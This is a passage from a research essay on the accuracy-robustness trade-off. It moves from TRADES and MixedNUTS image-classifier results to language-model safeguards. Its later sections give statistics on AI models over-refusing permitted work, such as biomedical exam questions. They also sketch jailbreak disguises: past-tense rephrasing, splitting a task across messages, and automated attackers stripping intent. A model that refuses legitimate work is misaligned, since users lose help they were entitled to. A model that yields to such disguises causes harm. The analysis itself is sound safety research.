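$R_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is the classifier's robust error, and $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier could have. $R_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$, where $Y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), and $R^*_\phi$ is the lowest value this average could take.

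The bracket is an upper bound on natural error, which follows from an earlier result about losses of this type. The last term bounds boundary error. If an alteration changes the sign of the score, then $f(X)f(X+\delta)$ is negative and $\phi$ is greater than 1, so the average is at least the share of inputs whose label the attacker can change.

The inequality holds for every classifier and every data distribution. Zhang and colleagues also proved that its two sides can be arbitrarily close in the worst case, so no bound of this kind that covers all distributions could be tighter. In a test with handwritten ones and threes, the two sides differed by less than 0.007.

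The bound does not determine which weight to use, because dividing by a positive $\lambda$ never changes the sign of the product. It also sets no minimum on the loss of clean accuracy, because a single classifier can bring both terms on the right-hand side to zero if the classes are far enough apart.

Training on CIFAR-10 relies on several steps that the theorem does not cover. For other choices of $\phi$, the theorem applies a further function to the bracket. Zhang and colleagues leave this function out, hoping that a suitable $\lambda$ will compensate. The theorem also concerns only two labels, and they extended the loss to ten by analogy. It concerns the whole distribution of pictures, while training uses a sample. Finally, the ten-step search may miss the worst alteration, which would make the second term too small, and the total may then no longer be an upper bound.

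### Exchange rates on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with different weights on the robustness term and tested each version with a 20-step PGD attack. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the points of robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost since the previous row.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
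|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Individual steps are noisy because accuracy at the same weight varied between runs by a few tenths of a point and sometimes more, but the overall trend is clear. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.30 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.15, a gain of 4.2 points for each point lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.29 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.96, a gain of 1.1 points for each point lost.

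Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy for robustness depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally bad, raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 reduces total mistakes only if attackers have altered more than 19% of the pictures. The threshold is 47% for the move from 1 to 5, and 75% for the last step of that move, from 4 to 5.

Splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error helps explain why the rate gets worse. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 1, boundary error fell by 22.45 points, and a 4.30-point rise in natural error cancelled about a fifth of that. From 1 to 5, boundary error fell by another 11.25 points, but the rise in natural error cancelled almost half of it. Robust error includes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so it doesn't fall when a vulnerable correct answer becomes a wrong one.

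Worsening rates are also built into the method. Let $A$ be the accuracy term of the loss and $B$ the robustness term before weighting. If training finds the exact minimum at a weight $w_1$ and again at a higher weight $w_2$, and $B$ falls between them, then

$$w_1 \;\leq\; \frac{A_2 - A_1}{B_1 - B_2} \;\leq\; w_2.$$

The fraction is the increase in the accuracy loss for each unit of robustness loss removed. When the weight rises from 0.1 to 1, the fraction must lie between 0.1 and 1, and when the weight rises from 1 to 5, it must lie between 1 and 5. The weight therefore caps how much accuracy loss training adds for each unit of robustness loss it removes, and the improvements that add the least accuracy loss per unit come first. The inequality applies to exact minima of the loss rather than to accuracy on test images, but the measured rates moved in the direction it suggests.

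On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. That is a gain of about 18 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an easier task. A more likely reason is that most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which is how Schmidt and colleagues explained MNIST's greater robustness. The distance between classes does not explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues found that the closest pictures with different labels are about seven times the attacker's limit apart in both datasets.

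### Results under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, which had 95.29% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Under TRADES, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2 points at either weight.

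AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published the following year, lowered the measured robust accuracy of the network with a weight of 6 to 53.08%, so the original estimate was about three and a half points too high. This correction is small compared with those for the 2018 defenses whose robust accuracy fell to zero when Athalye and colleagues attacked them properly.

TRADES also did well against attacks that its designers did not choose. Their TRADES entry won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. The five best attacks needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool this entry than to fool the runner-up. However, the attackers could see only the labels that each classifier returned, so their task was harder than that of an attacker with full access to the network.

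### Moving along a curve and shifting it

If a developer varies only the weight and keeps the network, the data and the training method fixed, the resulting pairs of clean and robust accuracy form a curve. Moving along the curve raises one accuracy and lowers the other. A new method shifts the curve if it raises either accuracy while the other stays the same.

TRADES seems to have improved the trade-off relative to ordinary adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods under the same 20-step attack. The network by Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy, and TRADES with a weight of 1 was higher by 1.34 and 2.10 points, respectively.

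Two results are often not enough to show whether a method has shifted the trade-off curve between accuracy and robustness. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a small PreActResNet-18 trained with the HAT method has 61.50% clean accuracy and 28.88% robust accuracy. A much larger WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 has 60.86% and 30.03%. The HAT network has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, and it also trained on a million synthetic images.

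Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) designed helper-based adversarial training (HAT). In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, they studied how adversarial training changes the margin, the distance from a picture to the decision boundary. They found that the margin grows more than necessary in some directions, which reduces accuracy. For example, moving the boundary too far from pictures of cats leaves less room for pictures of dogs. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found excessive margins and attributes part of the trade-off to them.

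HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss to hold the boundary back. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula for the extra training pictures, called helper examples:

$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2\,(x_{\text{adv}} - x),$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered picture that the attack found. A helper example goes twice as far in the same direction. If the attack raises a colour value in a picture of a cat by 8 steps, the helper example raises it by 16. Its label comes from an ordinary network that the attack can fool, so it may be "dog". The TRADES terms push the network to keep calling the picture a cat after 8 steps, while the new term pushes it to switch to "dog" by 16. The boundary should then settle somewhere in between.

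Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT makes classifiers noticeably more accurate without making them less robust, which would shift the trade-off curve. RobustBench results reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, give this some support. A HAT network trained with extra data has 91.47% clean and 62.83% robust accuracy. Another network trained with extra data has almost the same robust accuracy, 62.76%, but only 89.48% clean accuracy. The HAT network is deeper, which may explain part of its two-point advantage in clean accuracy.

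### Combining two finished classifiers

MixedNUTS provides clearer evidence of a shift. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined an ordinary classifier with a robust one without training either any further. The mixture gives label $i$ the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{robust}},$$

where $\alpha$ is between ½ and 1. The ordinary classifier puts all its probability on its preferred label.

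This works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. In effect, the ordinary classifier determines the answer only when the robust one has low confidence. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and, for an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust classifier gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 45%. The ordinary classifier predicts "cat", so the mixture gives "cat" 56% and "dog" 40%. Now suppose an attacker alters the picture so that the ordinary classifier predicts "dog". If the robust classifier gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the mixture still predicts "cat", by 56% to 36%.

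Before mixing, MixedNUTS adjusts the robust classifier's scores to widen the gap between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. After attacking a sample of pictures, the developer searches 512 combinations to find good values for the adjustment's three parameters and $\alpha$. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop. The developer can repeat it later to choose a different balance, whereas TRADES requires training a new network for every weight.

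Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Robust classifier | Ordinary classifier | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27%, 71.07% | 98.50%, 0% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22%, 42.67% | 91.38%, 0% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92%, 59.56% | 86.18%, 0% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy compared with the robust classifier alone. It recovered about half of the gap in clean accuracy between the two components there, and a little over a third on the other datasets. (The loss of 4.27 points that Bunzel gives for MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10 matches the 95.23% clean accuracy of an earlier mixing method. The loss for MixedNUTS itself is 4.31 points.)

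A defense like this could look robust only because attackers can't get useful gradients from it. The ordinary classifier's all-or-nothing answers provide no gradient, so Bai and colleagues' version of AutoAttack uses a smooth substitute. It also partly bypasses the adjustment of the scores. Without that bypass, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 would have been 42.97% instead of 41.80%.

The mixtures in the table are larger than either component, and their ordinary classifiers were trained on extra data. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks with TRADES at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6, then mixed only the networks trained at 0 and 6. Varying the balance of the mixture gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than varying the TRADES weight. A TRADES network as large as the mixture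 did no better than the original, although Bai and colleagues suspect that the training schedule did not suit its size.

### Why a tunable weight is not proof

A developer can weight two goals against each other even if they do not conflict. If one classifier could minimize both terms of the TRADES loss, exact training would reach both minimums at every positive weight, and the trade-off curve would be a single point. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on 50,000 pictures did not reach both minimums, but the sweep does not show whether a different method, network or dataset would. The same reasoning applies to language model losses that weigh robustness to jailbreaks against answering benign requests.

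A curve is an inherent limit only if no classifier can lie beyond it. Tsipras and colleagues proved such a limit for their 901-feature problem, but the TRADES curve on CIFAR-10 is not an inherent limit, because Bai and colleagues got past it with two networks that TRADES had already produced. There may still be a limit further out. In their main experiments, the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS was still below that of its ordinary component, by 3.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.30 points on CIFAR-100, and an attacker could still defeat it on more than half of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

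## What does the vision result predict about refusals?

The vision result predicts unavoidable false refusals only where a benign request has the same wording as a disguised harmful one. A safeguard that stops every disguised request has to refuse that wording, whoever sends it. If there is no overlap, a safeguard can be robust without refusing any benign requests. If there is some, the average false refusal rate may barely rise, while people who work in a field such as chemistry or biology have a noticeable share of their requests refused.

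### Translating the terms

A safeguard sorts requests into harmful and benign. If "positive" means harmful, the vision terms translate as follows:

| Term | Image classifier | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A label such as "cat" | Harmful or benign |
| Perturbation set | All alterations that change no colour value by more than $\epsilon$ | All rewordings, suffixes and other disguises that keep a request's harmful purpose |
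| Clean error | Share of unaltered pictures it labels wrongly | Share of benign requests it refuses, and share of undisguised harmful requests it lets through |
| Robust error | Share of pictures it gets wrong after the worst permitted alteration | Share of harmful requests it lets through in at least one permitted wording |
| Boundary error | Share of pictures it gets right until an attacker alters them | Share of harmful requests it stops when undisguised but lets through in some other wording |
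| Always-"positive" classifier | Gives every picture the same label | Refuses every request |

Errors on harmful requests add up as they do for images. If a safeguard lets through 2% of harmful requests as first written and another 10% only when an attacker rewords them, its robust error is 12%. This total does not include refusals of benign requests, so a developer has to measure those separately.

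An image classifier can fail on a clean image only by mislabeling it, but a language model can fail on a benign request by refusing it or by answering it badly. Clean accuracy therefore has two counterparts in a language model, the false refusal rate and the quality of the answers it gives. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers does not separate the two.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) separated refusals from wrong answers in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. The AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for biology and other sensitive subjects. The model refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which imitates US medical licensing exams. With refusals counted as errors, it scored 79.7%, while three other models scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. It was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, so refusals accounted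 for almost all of the loss on this benchmark. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so it had not simply avoided the hard ones.

Filters can also lower the quality of answers. Anthropic said at the launch that it would send flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some flagged prompts got an answer from the weaker model and others got a refusal. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the filters detect such tasks and send them to Opus 4.8. When a legitimate security question is rerouted this way, it doesn't count as a false refusal, but the user gets a worse answer than Fable 5 could give.

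Some answers also fall between help and refusal, and a simple count of refusals misses them. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave models research prompts about proteins at three levels of risk. At the highest level, which covered toxins and the most dangerous pathogens, nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help.

### A one-sided threat

In the usual vision setting, an attacker may alter any picture, making a cat pass for a dog or a dog for a cat. People who attack a language model's safeguards want harmful help, so they disguise harmful requests as benign ones. They rarely have a reason to make benign requests look harmful, although someone could plant alarming text in a document to make a model refuse to process it.

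Other filters face the same situation. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point out that a spammer tries to make spam look like ordinary mail and never the other way round. In their formal version, the classifier computes a score $g(x)$ for each input and assigns it to the sensitive class (for a safeguard, harmful requests) if

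$$g(x) + \tau > 0.$$

The developer chooses $\tau$. Raising it makes sensitive inputs harder to disguise, but the classifier then mislabels more ordinary inputs as sensitive. If $\tau$ is high enough, the classifier labels every input sensitive, which makes it perfectly robust but always wrong about ordinary inputs.

A safeguard that refuses everything is therefore a perfect defense against a one-sided attacker. Its robust error is zero because that error counts only harmful requests, and all its mistakes are refusals of benign ones. In the TRADES toy problem, by contrast, the classifier that always answers "positive" still had a robust error of 50%.

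If a safeguard stops every permitted wording of a harmful request, including the undisguised one, its only possible mistakes are false refusals. This closes one gap in the argument from images to refusals, because a robust safeguard's extra mistakes could otherwise all be harmful requests that it lets through.

Applied directly to refusals, the two-sided theory can even predict the opposite of over-refusal. In the Gaussian example by Dobriban and colleagues, the best robust classifier gives up accuracy on the rare class. Harmful requests are rare, so the same reasoning would predict a safeguard that refuses less.

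The prediction changes if the attacker can move only the rare class. Suppose the limit is still 0.5 and the developer wants to catch 62% of the rare class under attack, the same share that the ordinary classifier catches without an attack. The developer then has to move the boundary 0.5 towards the common class, which raises errors on that class from 4.5% to 11.6%.

### The overlap condition

The following condition for an inherent cost is original reasoning rather than a published theorem. Let $H$ be the set of harmful requests that an attacker might start from, and let $\Delta(h)$ be all the permitted wordings of a request $h$, including $h$ itself. The union of these sets is

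$$U = \bigcup_{h\in H}\Delta(h).$$

Assume that the safeguard sees only the text of a request and always treats the same text in the same way. To stop every wording of every harmful request, it must refuse every text in $U$. It must therefore also refuse any benign request whose text is in $U$. If $B$ is the distribution of benign requests, then

$$\text{false refusal rate} \;\geq\; \Pr_{x\sim B}\,[x\in U].$$

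A benign request can be in $U$ because people with different intentions can send the same text. A parent and a poisoner might both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the poisoner uses the parent's exact words, a safeguard that blocks the poisoner's request also blocks the parent's.

A safeguard that refused the texts in $U$ and nothing else would reach this minimum. If no benign requests are in $U$, the minimum is zero and no benign request has to be refused. Developers might still fail to build such a safeguard, just as they may fail to find a robust image classifier that exists in theory.

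The closest published argument, by Bhagoji and colleagues, concerns pairs of pictures from different classes that are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The distance is $2\epsilon$ because their attacker can alter pictures from both classes. If only harmful inputs can be altered, a conflict arises only when a benign input is within $\epsilon$ of a harmful one. Conflicts are therefore rarer, but a safeguard that must stop every attack has to refuse the benign user in each one.

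Robustness accounts for only part of this minimum. Some harmful users ask openly, in the same words as benign users, so even a safeguard that stops only undisguised harmful requests must refuse those words. A safeguard that is also robust to disguises must additionally refuse benign requests that match a disguised harmful request but no undisguised one.

The size of the overlap has to be measured, and image datasets give little guidance. Yang and colleagues found large distances between classes, but they note that standard datasets are quite clean. Pictures of dogs that look like cats may exist, but they mostly do not appear in these datasets. Chatbot traffic, however, includes ambiguous requests because nobody removes them.

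The minimum also depends on what information the safeguard receives. If that includes verification that a question comes from a laboratory, the safeguard can answer the laboratory and refuse a stranger who sends the same text. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes Anthropic's plan to give biologists access to its most capable models through "trusted access pathways". Such pathways could reduce the overlap without making the safeguard easier to fool, if attackers cannot pass as verified users.

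### Stopping most attacks instead of all

If a safeguard is allowed to leave part of $U$ open, it only has to refuse the benign requests in the rest. The minimum could fall a lot if the open part contains many benign requests and few attacks.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, studied a similar relaxation for image classifiers. They required a classifier to withstand all but a small share $\rho$ of the permitted alterations to each input, with the alterations chosen at random. For two Gaussian classes and alterations limited in Euclidean distance, they measured the gap between the lowest achievable error under this requirement and the lowest error on unaltered inputs. As the number of features $d$ grows, the gap disappears at a rate of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any $\rho$ above zero, but it remains when $\rho$ is zero.

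In a space with many dimensions, a random alteration is almost always nearly parallel to the decision boundary. With 3,072 features and alterations limited to a size of 0.5, about 99% of random alterations move an input towards the boundary by less than 0.02. An attacker who picks the worst direction can move it by the full 0.5.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, their method had 93.82% clean accuracy, about half a point below ordinary training. For 88.55% of test pictures, the network withstood at least 99% of random alterations. But against PGD, which searches for damaging alterations, its accuracy was 0.71%. Similarly, a safeguard that stops 99% of possible disguises for a harmful request offers little protection if attackers can search for the remaining 1%.

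Limiting the number of attempts makes that search harder. Suppose each disguise independently has a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker then succeeds about 10% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. A developer who closes accounts after a few blocked requests can therefore leave more of $U$ open at the same risk. This advantage disappears once someone publishes a disguise that works, because the next attacker needs only one attempt.

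### Small averages and concentrated costs

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that chemistry makes up 1% of benign requests, that 5% of these chemistry requests are in $U$, and that no other benign requests are. The lowest possible false refusal rate is then

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005,$$

or 0.05% overall, but it is 5% for chemists. Out of a million benign requests, the safeguard refuses 500, all of them among the 10,000 about chemistry.

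An ordinary test could miss this. If the developer tries 1,000 benign requests chosen at random, there is about a 61% chance that the safeguard will refuse none of them. Even a safeguard that refused half of all chemistry questions would have an average false refusal rate of only 0.5%. To find these false refusals, the developer has to test chemistry separately.

Adversarial training also concentrates image classifiers' errors in certain classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 15.5% of unaltered pictures on average but 32.8% of the cats. Adversarial training increased errors on cats and dogs much more than on cars and ships. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports such gaps across datasets and types of network, and attributes them partly to classes that share features. Safety training may similarly increase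 refusals of benign chemistry questions more than of other benign questions, because chemistry questions share so much vocabulary with harmful requests.

Claude Fable 5 illustrates how refusals can be rare on average but concentrated in particular fields. Anthropic said at the model's launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Okonkwo and colleagues found refusal rates between 8.0% and 99.4% on their biomedical benchmarks, with the highest on a test of diagnosing rare diseases. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first is a percentage of sessions and the others are percentages of exam questions.

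The refusals were uneven within MedQA as well. Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of the refused questions but 45.1% of the answered ones. This implies that the model refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the others, so a medical student revising biochemistry would have been refused far more often than a doctor asking about treatment.

### Rival predictions

These refusals may have been avoidable. The explanations for the accuracy loss in vision lead to different predictions about how false refusals would change as safeguards improve.

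If benign and disguised harmful requests really overlap, false refusals in the affected fields should stop falling at some level above zero. Better models and more data would not lower them further as long as the safeguard has to stop the same attacks with the same information about the user. Dohmatob (2020) proved limits of this kind for attacks on any possible classifier in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*. The limits depend on how the classes lie relative to each other.

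If safeguards refuse benign requests because they were trained on too few examples or classify requests poorly, more data and more capable models should reduce false refusals without any loss of robustness. An expert would be able to tell the refused requests apart from disguised attacks. In vision, training on extra images recovered part of the accuracy that robust training had lost on CIFAR-10.

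**Harmless inputs treated as attacks.** Developers may also train a safeguard on "attacks" that are no longer harmful. Suppose a program rewords "How do I kill a person?" as "How do I kill a process?" and keeps the label "harmful". The safeguard then learns to refuse a harmless question. Since refusing it stops no attack, correcting the label would reduce false refusals without reducing robustness.

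A classifier can ignore changes that matter and still react to ones that do not if the permitted alterations do not match human judgement, as in the digit experiments by Tramèr and colleagues. Biology safeguards seem to have a similar problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals depend on the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. A model may refuse a harmless task because it contains a flagged keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Weidener and colleagues also found that more refusals do not always mean better detection. They scored how well each model's refusals distinguished between levels of risk, and Grok 4.20 scored best but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. These prompts were not jailbreaks, so the results provide little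 evidence of what models lose by resisting adaptive attacks.

A change to Fable 5 provides a more direct test. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring dual-use work (which could serve both research and weapons) such as virology and toxicology. According to NDTV Profit, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind its classifier, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful content.

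If the new classifier is as robust as the old one, overlap between harmful and harmless requests did not make most of the earlier blocks necessary. The change came quickly, which suggests that Anthropic had defined harmful requests too broadly and did not have to wait for a more capable model. But checking that the new classifier still catches harmful content does not show that it withstands adaptive attacks as well as the old one.

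A permanent floor on over-refusal is most plausible in the fields that remain blocked, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need the same information about a virus. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain in any case, because some very low-risk requests "fall within the classifier's safety margin". This margin allows for uncertainty about which requests are harmful, so a better classifier might need a smaller one.

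## Where does the analogy with image classifiers break?

Most differences between images and text weaken the prediction that robust safeguards must refuse more benign requests, but none refutes it. A language model can give a partial answer instead of refusing, and it can reason for longer before it responds. Both seem to reduce how much helpfulness is lost to safety. Many refusals of ambiguous requests would also happen without an attacker, so robustness doesn't cause them. The size of the remaining loss is unknown because researchers have not agreed on which disguises a safeguard has to withstand. Jailbreaks often lower the quality of the answers that attackers get, which makes defense somewhat easier, but the strongest attacks on the most capable models now reduce answer quality very little.

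### No agreed set of disguises

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well defined because researchers have agreed on a limit for how much an attack may change an image, usually 8/255 for each colour value. Text has no such limit. Someone can ask for the same harmful help in different words, in another language, inside a story or over several messages, and no accepted distance measure covers all of these changes.

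Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the limit on pixel changes does not carry over to language models. An attack on an image classifier starts from a particular picture and has to keep it recognisable, since replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. Limiting pixel changes is a rough way to enforce this. Developers want a language model never to give harmful help, whatever the prompt says, so an attacker does not have to stay close to any original prompt.

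In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define a jailbreak in terms of an original harmful prompt $P$. The attacker turns $P$ into a new prompt $T(P)$, and succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of $P$. However, $T$ can be any transformation.

Robust accuracy has no single value until someone restricts $T$. Suppose a safeguard stops 98 of 100 harmful requests as first written. It stops 90 if attackers may use synonyms, 75 if they may also translate, and 40 if they may also split the task over several messages. Its robust accuracy on harmful requests is 90%, 75% or 40%, depending on which disguises $T$ includes.

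The rate of false refusals depends on the same choice. A larger set of disguises covers more of the wordings that benign users send, so as the set grows, the lowest possible false refusal rate can only rise or stay the same. Tasks split across messages could cause especially many false refusals, because each part may be an ordinary question from a chemistry student. A safeguard that reads each message on its own can stop the attacker only by refusing some of the student's questions too.

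In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) give an example of how much the set of test questions matters. They tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with prompts full of examples of a model complying with harmful requests. This attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of harmful questions, but up to 25% when they rephrased the same questions in the past tense.

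Many of those extra successes were doubtful. In one case, the question was how people used to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. The model described familiar methods such as paraphrasing without a citation, and the automated grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, although nothing in the answer was illegal. Putting the question in the past tense may have made it harmless, much as some permitted changes to a handwritten digit turn it into a different digit.

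The lack of a fixed set also makes robustness harder to test. Rando and colleagues note that human experts still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas automated searches for adversarial images have outperformed people for years. Developers have no equivalent of AutoAttack that they can run to get a fairly reliable figure. A safeguard that appears robust without refusing more benign requests may only have been tested against weak attacks, as were the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018.

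A defender of the analogy can answer that the limit on alterations to images is also a convention. Tramèr and colleagues showed that no simple measure of distance between images matches human judgement. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks against rotations, and the networks became more accurate on unaltered images. The trade-off therefore depends on the chosen alterations in both fields. Researchers can also choose a set of alterations for text. Zaremba and colleagues, for example, combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful prompts and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses to each prompt.

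This reply preserves the general prediction that withstanding more disguises can require more refusals. But figures from image classifiers, such as the loss of about eight points on CIFAR-10, don't carry over to language models, and how many more refusals to expect from them is unknown.

### Ambiguity without an attacker

The correct label for a CIFAR-10 image doesn't depend on who submits it, but the right response to a language model request can. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why, and that safety systems usually lack this information. Their choices are therefore partly arbitrary, and they refuse some legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones.

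A parent and a poisoner can ask the same question about cleaning products without disguising anything, and a safeguard that receives only the text has to refuse both or answer both. Refusing the parent is a clean error, meaning a mistake on undisguised input, and should not be attributed to robustness. A researcher could measure the refusals that robustness adds by comparing two safeguards that stop the same undisguised harmful requests, only one of which also stops the disguised ones. If the ordinary safeguard refuses 4% of benign biology questions and the robust one refuses 5%, robustness accounts for only one of the five percentage points. Robustness therefore probably causes fewer unnecessary refusals than raw refusal rates suggest.

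Safeguards can also handle ambiguity inconsistently. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was slightly blunter. One of these responses was a mistake, and which one depends on whether the details are too dangerous to share. Better training could fix this inconsistency without a trade-off.

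However, ambiguity and robustness are hard to separate fully, because attackers exploit ambiguity. Zaremba and colleagues used another language model as an automated attacker and told it to obtain information relevant to a harmful prompt. Early on, it typically tried removing any sign of bad intent. This often left a dual-use question, which the target model could answer without breaking its policy.

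Suppose 60 of every 100 people with harmful aims state their purpose openly. An ordinary safeguard can stop those 60 without refusing anyone else. Once those 60 learn to leave their purpose out, all 100 send the same neutral question that benign users send, and the safeguard can stop them only by refusing everyone who asks it. Robustness then requires refusing benign users, so the analogy is most likely to hold for dual-use subjects.

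Wybitul proposes showing dual-use answers only to verified users, similar to Anthropic's plan for biologists. The proposal is high-level and untested, and it would give attackers a reason to steal or borrow verified accounts.

### Partial answers

An image classifier has to pick a label, and the label is either right or wrong. A language model has more options when a request is risky, such as explaining the general principles and leaving out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

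Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call this a safe completion, and the company used it to train GPT-5. Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples that consult a written safety policy and then choose one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and its reward for each response is

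$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal.

The following scores are invented, but they show how the reward works for a dual-use question:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
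| Explanation with some borderline details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The general explanation scores highest. A model that had learned only to comply or refuse would have to choose between the responses in the first and last rows.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the new method. This second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because the two models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the responses.

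In the controlled experiment, the new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

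Human reviewers mostly agreed. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment: rated the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: responses rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

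The remaining mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point without making responses less safe.

These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a change in training improved one without worsening the other. In the terms used for TRADES, the change shifted the curve. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from the company that developed the method, and the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, not from attackers trying to defeat these particular models.

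The method may also help against attackers, because an attacker gains less by hiding the reason for asking if training focuses on whether the answer is safe. But Yuan and colleagues themselves describe attackers who begin with a legitimate-looking discussion and then push the model towards operational details, and a model willing to start such a discussion gives them the chance to do this.

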